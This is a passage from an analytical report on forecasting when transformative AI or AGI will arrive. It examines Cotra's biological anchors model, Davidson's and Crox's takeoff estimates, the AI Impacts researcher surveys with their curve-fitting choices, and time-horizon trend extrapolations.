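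Training compute is proportional to H, and a year contains about 3 × 10^7 seconds. A task with a one-year horizon therefore needs 7.5 orders of magnitude more compute than a task with a one-second horizon. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and made separate estimates for short, medium and long ones. Three more anchors replace the formula or part of it:

- The human lifetime, the 10^24 operations that one of Davidson's rules also uses. Cotra centres her estimate more than three orders higher, since machines need far more examples than people do.
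- The genome. The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, and a long horizon.
- Evolution. The 10^41 operations in Davidson's evolution rule come from about 10^21 animals alive at any moment, each performing about 10^4 operations per second (roughly the rate of a nematode worm), over 10^16 seconds.

For each anchor, the table gives Cotra's median estimate of the computing power required with 2020 methods, her weight for it, and her forecast of how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement.

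| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
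| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| More than any of these | | 10% | | |

In the last case the model allows no transformative AI this century, so the cumulative probability can never pass 90% by 2100.

Cotra also updated on the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived, but she applied the update to levels of computing power instead of years. If a transformative model needed only 10^23 operations, the amount used to train DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, some company would probably have built one already. She set the probability below that level to zero and discounted the levels from 10^23 to 10^27, with smaller discounts at higher levels. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. It also lowers the yearly chance of transformative AI in the early 2020s. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, was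 still inside the discounted range in 2025.

### Turning compute into dates

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. She assumed that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which would grow by 3% a year. A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, and she assumed that the price of an operation would halve every 2.5 years.

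These inputs allow a rough check of the median. If the US economy was worth $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches its ceiling around 2042 and is about $540 billion in 2052. A dollar then buys 10^17 × 2^(32/2.5), or 7 × 10^20 operations, so the largest affordable run is about 4 × 10^32. By then, better algorithms have cut the medium-horizon requirement to 3 × 10^31 at best, under a tenth of what is affordable. The long-horizon requirement is still at least 10^34, or 25 times too much. The median therefore falls after the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, has probably become affordable and before the long-horizon one has.

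Alexander reports that the full calculation gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The yearly chances are calculated from these figures, with "almost 80%" taken as 79%.

| Period | Probability | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2031 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2031 to 2052 | 40% | 2.8% |
| 2052 to 2100 | 29% | 1.8% |

The hazard rate rises and then falls, because spending hits its ceiling, which slows compute growth, and because the 10% reserved for "more than any of these" makes up a growing share of the remaining probability. With that 10% reserved, the 2020 model could not have produced the 97% by 2100 in Cotra's 2022 forecast, so either she had dropped the reserve or Epoch AI's interpolation overshot.

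### The yearly chance hidden in the spread

In a model like this, the yearly chance has three components:

yearly chance = probability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained that year / survival probability

The medians of Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, from 10^28 to 10^41. Together the anchors get 90% of the probability, so each order of magnitude gets about 7% on average. Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude gives a log-uniform prior over compute. If compute grows by the same factor every year, this is equivalent to a uniform prior over dates, which has a rising hazard rate.

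The speed of growth therefore matters as much as the anchors. Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and put the gap to cross at twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's spread. He writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold growth. The number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor, which gives 12/0.556, or about 22 years, at 3.6-fold growth and 12/1.029, or about 12 years, at 10.7-fold.

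The last column below assumes 7% per order of magnitude and a survival probability of 90%.

| Growth in effective compute | Orders gained per year | Years to gain twelve orders | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 30 | 3.1% |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 22 | 4.3% |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 12 | 8.0% |

The row for 2.5-fold growth probably describes Cotra's model better than the row for 3.6-fold growth. Her forecasts for the years after 2025 together imply growth of 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year, and the row's thirty years, counted from 2020, end in 2050, close to her median. Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth of physical compute alone, before gains from algorithms.

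Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. Successive medians for the short, medium and long horizons are about 3.5 orders of magnitude apart. Moving from one to the next changes the date by almost nine years if growth is 2.5-fold a year, and by a little over three years if it is 10.7-fold.

### Algorithmic progress

According to Alexander, Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Her main error was about algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She also made a smaller error by not accounting for the fact that training runs would get longer.

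In a passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra warned about this input, saying she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main evidence was OpenAI's finding, which Davidson also used, that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every sixteen months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow test with a clear score but could not do the same for a transformative model.

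Most of the error came from the evidence Cotra used rather than from her adjustment to it. Replacing 30% with the unadjusted 68% raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to 4.7-fold and shortens the time to gain twelve orders of magnitude from 22 years to 18. Using 200% raises growth to 8.3-fold and shortens the time to 13 years. Alexander explains that later research found measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. By 2019 the 2012 standard was easy to meet and left little room for improvement, while there was still plenty to gain on the harder tasks at the frontier of AI.

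The yearly tripling is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists estimates from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of prices, all putting the gain at about three- or fourfold a year. It argues that their agreement is a coincidence, since they describe different things. If the true gain were twofold, growth would be about 7-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and the twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years, which is still much closer to the measured case than to Cotra's.

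### Crox's report card on Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model of how AI could speed up its own development sets the compute requirement in the same way as Cotra's, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes, and adds the effect of AI systems automating research. It forecast full automation of the economy around 2040. John Crox updated its inputs in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). Alexander writes that Epoch AI's measurements alone bring the date to 2030, but they were one of two changes Crox made and account for only about half of the shift.

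| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's originals | 2040 |
| Growth in effective compute of about 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2 × 10^32 operations, not 10^36 | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth as training runs become too expensive, and got a mean of about 2030. The 12-fold growth figure comes from the same Epoch AI research as Alexander's 10.7-fold, rounded slightly differently.

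Crox calls the change in growth uncontroversial and the change in the requirement debatable. To set the requirement, he first estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Crox started from the effective compute of the late-2024 systems, about 10^27 operations measured against the algorithms of 2022, and arrived at a requirement of 2 × 10^32. That is a gap of 5.3 orders of magnitude, which 12-fold growth a year would close in about 4.9 years, around the end of 2029.

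The measured growth affects the yearly chance by raising the number of orders of magnitude of compute gained each year, and the new requirement affects it by moving the probability to levels of compute that developers will reach sooner. The new requirement also replaces the biological comparison with evidence about what AI systems can do, which seems an improvement even though the 2.5% is a guess. The result does not depend much on that guess, since using 1% would raise the requirement only to 5 × 10^32. It depends more on the assumed gap of six orders of magnitude. Crox allows that the gap could be twelve, and the extra six would take five or six more years even at 12-fold growth a year.

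### Why the sensitivity analysis missed it

Sensitivity analysis is supposed to catch an input that can ruin the result. Cotra published a spreadsheet in which readers could change her inputs, and she discussed which ones were important. Alexander points out that her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecasts made in early 2026.

Alexander tried the spreadsheet in 2022. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut the ceiling on spending to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2%, slowed the fall in hardware prices, and sped up algorithmic progress so that the computing required halves every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is less reassuring than it looks because his changes partly cancelled. Faster algorithms pull the date forward, while lower spending and slower hardware progress push it back.

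Algorithmic progress also has two inputs, the speed of improvement and the limit on total improvement. The years below are for the medium-horizon anchor alone. The calculation uses Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices and assumes that improvement stops abruptly at the limit.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1,000-fold limit | Median requirement becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every two years | Kept | 2044 |
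| Requirement halves every two years | Removed | 2042 |
| Efficiency triples every year | Kept | 2044 |
| Efficiency triples every year | Removed | 2032 |

Faster algorithmic progress alone doesn't change the forecast, because progress only reaches its limit sooner. Removing the limit alone brings the forecast forward by two years, and changing both brings it forward by twelve. Varying one input at a time would therefore make each assumption look harmless. Alexander's remark that correcting algorithmic progress by itself would have brought the model very close is true only if the limit is removed too. Cotra allowed the short-horizon anchor a 100-fold improvement for the whole century, which takes just over four years at a tripling each year.

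In a related criticism that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the model is overconfident because it uses fixed numbers instead of probability distributions for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. As an invented example, suppose effective compute has an 80% chance of growing 2.5-fold a year and a 20% chance of growing tenfold. Over ten years it would grow by about four orders of magnitude in the first case and ten in the second. Suppose also that the compute needed has a 10% chance of falling within the first four orders and a 7% chance of falling within each of the next six. The chance of arrival within ten years is then 10% with slow growth and 52% with fast growth, for a weighted average of 18%. A forecaster who used only the more likely growth rate would report 10%.

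Asking other people for the inputs did not help either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters' median answers on hardware prices, spending and algorithms moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Hadshar and the institute found that some of these forecasts were already wrong by 2023, although the superforecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

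### Whether the anchors mean anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in December 2021 that estimates of this kind never work. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he noted that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People know that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people overlook this only because they understand neither process. He cited the AI scientist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for 2010 by comparing computers with the brain. In 2008, computers reached the power Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not follow.

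Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns assumptions the report does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. The evolution anchor is the natural limit, since engineers with as much computation as evolution used should do at least as well as blind selection did. But such a limit only supports a high cumulative probability by some late date. It does not determine the yearly chances before then, which depend mainly on the three neural-network anchors, which have 65% of the weight.

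Alexander's retrospective defended the model differently, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and that a model with only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same dates. Readers fairly objected that a method which counts the neurons of worms has little to do with the question, and that two bad estimates on opposite sides do not support the one in the middle. The cancelling also preserves only the median, because without the other anchors the curve would be narrower and the yearly chance near its centre higher.

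### New methods and a second route to AGI

Yudkowsky's other main objection was that AGI would come from a method nobody had yet found, rather than from the methods of 2020 run more cheaply. He argued that if the compute requirement halves every two to three years, researchers could have matched the AI of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the compute, which nobody believes.

The people whose replies Alexander collected conceded part of this. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with more compute only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than human effort has, and that researchers usually find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with.

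Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, compared the effects of software and hardware progress in computer chess. With modern software, an entrant could have won the 1995 world championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But for the standard of play reached in 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs hardly improve with more compute. The measured contribution of algorithms depends on whether the target is an old standard or a new one. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress rested on an old standard, so Christiano's result was evidence of her error four years before Crox measured it.

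Alexander judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by early 2026. The one relevant change he identified came around 2024, when models began using much more compute to reason while answering, and he thought it too small to break the trend. Some readers replied that this was exactly what Yudkowsky had predicted, since it sped up progress without larger training runs. Others answered that reasoning at that scale soon costs more than hiring people. Cotra's model includes only training compute, so it omits this source of progress.

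Yudkowsky's strongest point holds whichever side is right. If deep learning does not lead to AGI quickly, researchers have decades to find something better, which adds its own yearly chance of AGI to the chance from deep learning. Suppose new methods add a constant 2% a year to Cotra's curve, starting in 2020. Her 50% probability that AGI has not arrived by 2052 falls to 0.5 × 0.98^32, or 26%, and the median moves from 2052 to around 2039. The chance from other methods should still be included even if deep learning might fail altogether or a new method might need more compute. Those possibilities are reasons to lower the yearly chance from deep learning.

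### Thirty years away, and Moore's law

Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, the observation that AI forecasts always put success thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 median of 2052 was 32 years ahead. A forecaster who followed the law exactly would have a constant hazard rate of about 2.3% a year. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it did not match the law well. The match improved when he dropped every date after 2100, with a median of 25 years ahead. Cotra's record counts against the law, because her median date moved ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022.

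The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that the whole report depended on one assumption, that Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing) would continue. If it does, somebody can eventually afford any amount of computing, however absurd. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. But nostalgebraist had also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. He argued more generally that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that its author has barely studied, and he was right to suspect the estimate of algorithmic progress.

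Kokotajlo replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that the framework's output reflects whatever its user already believes. Kokotajlo answered that working with the spreadsheet had changed his mind, and that he regards such models as tools for refining intuitions. Yudkowsky's complaint is hard to answer for the anchors, because nobody can check them until a transformative model exists. It is weaker for growth in spending, prices and algorithms, because within five years data showed which of Cotra's numbers were wrong.

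## Surveys of AI researchers and the curves fitted to them

Davidson's and Cotra's models produce a yearly chance from inputs that a reader can dispute one at a time, while surveys collect dates directly from researchers. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each respondent gives three numbers rather than a yearly chance, and the analysts turn these into a curve, so the hazard rate depends on the analysts' choices as well as the researchers' opinions.

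### From three answers to one curve

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 edition of the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before and offered them $50 each. Of those they reached, 2,778 people (15%) replied. Usable dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, came from 1,714 respondents. Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

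The survey put each question in one of two forms, chosen at random:

- Fixed probabilities: in how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
- Fixed years: what is the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years? (The question about tasks says 40 instead of 50, a slip in an early edition that the team kept for consistency.)

Either form gives three points on a person's cumulative probability curve. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to these points, with density proportional to t^(k − 1) × exp(−t/θ). The shape parameter k determines how the hazard rate changes over time. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is an exponential prior. If k is above 1, the rate starts at zero and rises towards 1/θ, and if k is below 1, it starts high and falls towards 1/θ. Kokotajlo's hazard rate rises and then falls, which is not possible with a gamma distribution.

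In the fixed-probabilities form, the median answers about tasks were 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those times. Its hazard rate is 1.5% a year after one year and 3.8% after ten, and always stays below 5.9% (1/16.9).

Finally, the analysts average everyone's fitted probabilities for each calendar year. The average reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Averaging probabilities instead of dates also handles "never" answers, which count as a probability of zero in every year. The analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 90% chance of automating all occupations is about a million years, even though at most about one respondent in a hundred can have said "never".

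### What the gamma curve gets wrong

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, repeated the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a person's points but usually misses the third. Most of the misses are small, but in more than 15% of cases they are extreme, and the missed point is then always the 10% or the 90% one.

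He traces this to the fitting rule, which minimises the squared gap between the stated and fitted probabilities and so treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, cutting the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

Adamczewski then tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, other standard curves, and a fitting rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. None of these changes moved the average much, and he does not fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that squared-error fitting keeps errors in probability small, even though it fits odds poorly. If a sixth of the curves were ten percentage points too high, the average would rise by less than two points.

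The other choices matter far more. This table shows the years in which each of his curves reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Curve | How he combined respondents | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, his method | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

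The second row lists 2110 for a median that Grace and colleagues published as 2116. Adamczewski also quotes 2116 but does not explain the difference. He wrote his code from scratch, and small differences in cleaning the answers or fitting the curves could account for the gap because the occupations curve is almost flat around 2110. It rises there by between 0.15 and 0.3 percentage points a year, so six years corresponds to a difference of one or two points. The published median is just as sensitive to who answers. It differs by 6.3 years between researchers from the two conferences in the 2022 survey and those from the four added venues, while the median for tasks differs by three months. The figure to quote is 2116, and 2110 is useful only for comparison with Adamczewski's other curves.

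### Averaging and the shape of the hazard rate

The original tasks curve rises from 20% to 50% in 16 years, which implies an average yearly chance of 1 − (0.5/0.8)^(1/16), or 2.9%. The same calculation gives the other figures, counting from 2023.

| Curve | Until the 20% date | From 20% to 50% | From 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2.8% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| All occupations, original method | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
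| Tasks and occupations together, his method | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

In the two original curves, the yearly chance of AGI is almost constant up to each curve's median and much lower afterwards. In the reanalysis, the yearly chance more than triples. The same respondents therefore seem to expect AGI to become either less or more likely each year after the middle of the century, depending on how an analyst combines their answers.

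Suppose three experts each believe in a constant yearly chance, of 10%, 2% and 0.2%. The median of their curves is always the middle expert's curve, so its yearly chance stays at 2%. The mean curve's yearly chance starts at 4.1% and is under 0.8% after 50 years without an arrival, for the same reason as in the earlier example of two theories. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted, with the median giving later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

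He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. The mean seems the better choice for yearly chances because it treats each respondent as possibly right. The median describes a typical respondent, but it would not change if the 10% expert in the example had said 50%.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme forecasts. It puts the average of 0.1% and 10% at about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. Adamczewski could not use it, because for nearly every year many of the fitted curves have values indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result.

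The 2843 estimate deserves little trust under any method. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the latest year in their question about occupations was 2073. Their median answer for that year was a 10% chance, so the rest of the curve is extrapolated using the gamma distribution.

### Tasks and occupations

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for machines doing every occupation was more than sixty years later than the median for machines doing every task, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name one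 of the last jobs that machines would take over. People who have just thought of such a job may well give a later date for all jobs.

Another survey question offers a weak check on the two answers. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human level their own area had covered during their time in it. Extending that progress in a straight line gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. But people can judge their own subfield more easily than all human work, and Grace and colleagues warn that there is no clear link between the two.

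Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the 2023 survey. Six gave only the tasks figure, one gave both figures, and the rest gave neither. To prevent such selection, he combined the two questions with equal weight and got 2073. That date is a fair summary of what the respondents said, but it may be no closer to the truth than either of the two inconsistent answers it combines.

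### Whether respondents have a yearly chance in mind

Whether a question fixed the years or the probabilities made a large difference to the answers, though it should make none to someone with a settled forecast. The table shows the median answers about tasks and the yearly chances they imply. The medians come from separate answers, so together they may not match any one person's forecast.

| Form of the question | Median answers | Yearly chance in each period |
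|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 2.1%, 3.8%, 5.2% |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 1.0%, 2.5%, 1.7% |

People who named dates implied a yearly chance that keeps rising, while people who named probabilities implied one that rises and then falls. The survey assigned the two question forms at random, so both groups should hold much the same opinions. With the fitted curves, Grace and colleagues put the median 17 years away for the group that named dates and 34 years away for the group that named probabilities. Constant yearly chances of 4.0% and 2.0% would give the same medians.

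Laypeople's answers can depend much more on how a question is asked. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. AI researchers are used to numbers, so the way a question is asked may affect their answers less.

Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable, though he thinks aggregates are still useful. The purist seems right about the hazard rate, since a respondent who had one in mind would have no reason to double it when the question changes form. More likely, respondents have a rough sense of "soon" or "not soon", and the numbers they give depend on how the question is asked.

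This also makes it hard to measure how much experts disagree. The middle half of Adamczewski's combined curves give between a 1% and a 60% chance by 2048, equivalent to annual rates of 0.04% to 3.6%. Some of that ninetyfold range is real disagreement, and some comes from the question wording.

Changes over time are more reliable because the questions have stayed almost the same. The 10% date for tasks implies a yearly chance of 1.2% in the 2016 survey, 1.5% in 2022 and 2.6% in 2023. Between the 10% date and the median, the implied yearly chance is 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.9% in the same three surveys. The increase from 2022 to 2023 also appears in the fixed-probability answers alone, so mixing question forms did not cause it.

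The sample is a smaller problem than the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that optimists about the field may be more likely to take part in such surveys. But only 7.6% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, and the invitation said only that the subject was the future of AI progress. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected the tasks milestone about 11 years earlier than others. A perfectly representative sample would therefore have given somewhat earlier dates, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey.

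### How the 2016 forecasts scored

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as transcribing speech as well as a human or winning the World Series of Poker. Levermore (2023) checked them in February 2023. The experts had forecast when a leading laboratory could reach each milestone within a year if it tried, so Levermore allowed a year's delay and judged the forecasts as of 5.5 years after the survey. Ten milestones had been met, and the experts had expected about nine. Deciding which had been met took some judgement, and Levermore's 90% interval for the count was 7 to 15.

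Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Multiplying all their forecast waiting times by 1.5 would have given a score of about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29.

The experts had given the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, but not a probability for 5.5 years. Levermore rounded down, so a milestone with a 10% chance in 5 years and a 50% chance in 10 counted as having a 10% chance at 5.5 years. A reader suggested filling gaps in the fixed-years answers with a constant-risk model, which is an exponential prior, but doubted that constant risk was reasonable. The earliest date in those answers, 2026, was still three years away.

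For 13 of the 32 milestones, the experts' answers put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 10 years. A constant rate fitted only to the 50% answer gives a 32% chance by 5.5 years, while a separate constant rate for each five-year period gives 15%. The experts' answers imply a yearly chance of about 2% for the first five years and 11% for the next five, so they expected it to rise steeply.

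Filling the gaps in all 32 milestones with separate rates gives a Brier score of 0.22 and an expected total of 9.7 milestones reached, compared with the actual total of ten. Levermore's rounding therefore did little harm.

The experts predicted how many milestones would be met much better than they predicted the order. Levermore shuffled their dates among the milestones, got a score of 0.31, and concluded that the experts had some idea which areas would progress fastest. But a forecaster who gave every milestone the same 30% chance, the experts' own average, would have scored better than the shuffled dates, at 0.21. The experts' confident misses cancelled the benefit of whatever they knew about the order. For instance, they had given AI an 85% chance of beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, and by Levermore's count it had not.

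Levermore warns that accurate five-year forecasts may be weak evidence that forecasts for decades ahead will be accurate. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2066, 50 years after the survey. Experts can also disagree widely about long-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of the experts on another panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

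### Where expert medians stand in 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it said in its *FAQ* that the results would come soon, but its blog still had no post about them in May 2026. The 2023 figures are therefore the latest published from that series, and they predate three years of rapid progress. Several smaller groups have given dates since then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 results from its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel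 will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone is not reached this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to account for this gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. If the milestone has not yet been reached, the chance of reaching it in a given year is 1.7% until 2039, about 2.6% from then until 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century.

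| Group and date of survey | Event | Median | Constant yearly chance with that median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines better at all tasks | 2047 | 2.8% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines better at all occupations | 2116 | 0.7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2057 | 2.2% |
| National security experts, 2026 | AGI | 2032 | 11% |
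| Participants in a 2025 AI forecasting survey | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | 13% |

The fourth row comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The median respondent's best guess was 2032, and their 90% confidence date was 2040. If the best guess marks a 50% chance, the yearly chance rises from 11% before 2032 to 18% after it. The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Participation was voluntary, so the survey probably attracted people who already followed AI closely.

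The gap between 2% and 13% a year is too large for definitions alone to explain. A milestone that covers only mental work should be easier to reach than one that also includes folding laundry and installing wiring. Yet the institute's experts, who were asked about non-physical work, gave a later median than the researchers who were asked about every task. Who answers and how they are asked seem to matter more than the definitions.

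The institute's question concerns a future vote among the panellists, who may take years to agree that AGI has arrived, so its dates could be later than the event. An earlier question about that panel's votes led to a mistake. It asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) explains that a forecast that 30% of people will vote for an outcome does not show how likely that outcome is. The institute corrected its wording after titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and others pressed the point. The 2026 question on AGI asks for a probability, so it avoids this error.

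The panel has also underestimated recent progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI completes with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

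These misses suggest that the panel's yearly chances for the next few years are too low, but they are weaker evidence about the date of AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group forecast 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A forecaster can be right about next year's test scores and still be wrong about how many more years of such gains AGI will take.

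## The AI Futures Project's models and the shape of the trend

Unlike survey respondents, who give only a date, the AI Futures Project publishes the steps that lead from today's AI systems to its forecast. Its members choose a measurable property of AI systems, estimate its present level and growth rate, and calculate when it will reach the level a milestone requires. The calculation also depends on whether they assume the growth rate will change.

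The group's main measure has been the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR estimates it from software tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario relied partly on this trend, as did the AI Futures Model, which replaced that forecast in December 2025. The newer model has 33 parameters and simulates growth in computing power, research labour and algorithms. It originally used the time horizon to set how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains from better algorithms) the Automated Coder needs.

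### From a trend to a date

If the time horizon doubles at a steady pace,

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

In early 2026 Kokotajlo changed two of these inputs. He cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because METR's revised measurements and several new models showed faster growth. He also lowered the Automated Coder threshold at an 80% success rate from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This table applies the formula to his inputs, starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

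| Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Three years | 12.0 | September 2031 |
| 4 months | Three years | 12.0 | Spring 2030 |
| 5.5 months | One year | 10.4 | January 2031 |
| 4 months | One year | 10.4 | September 2029 |

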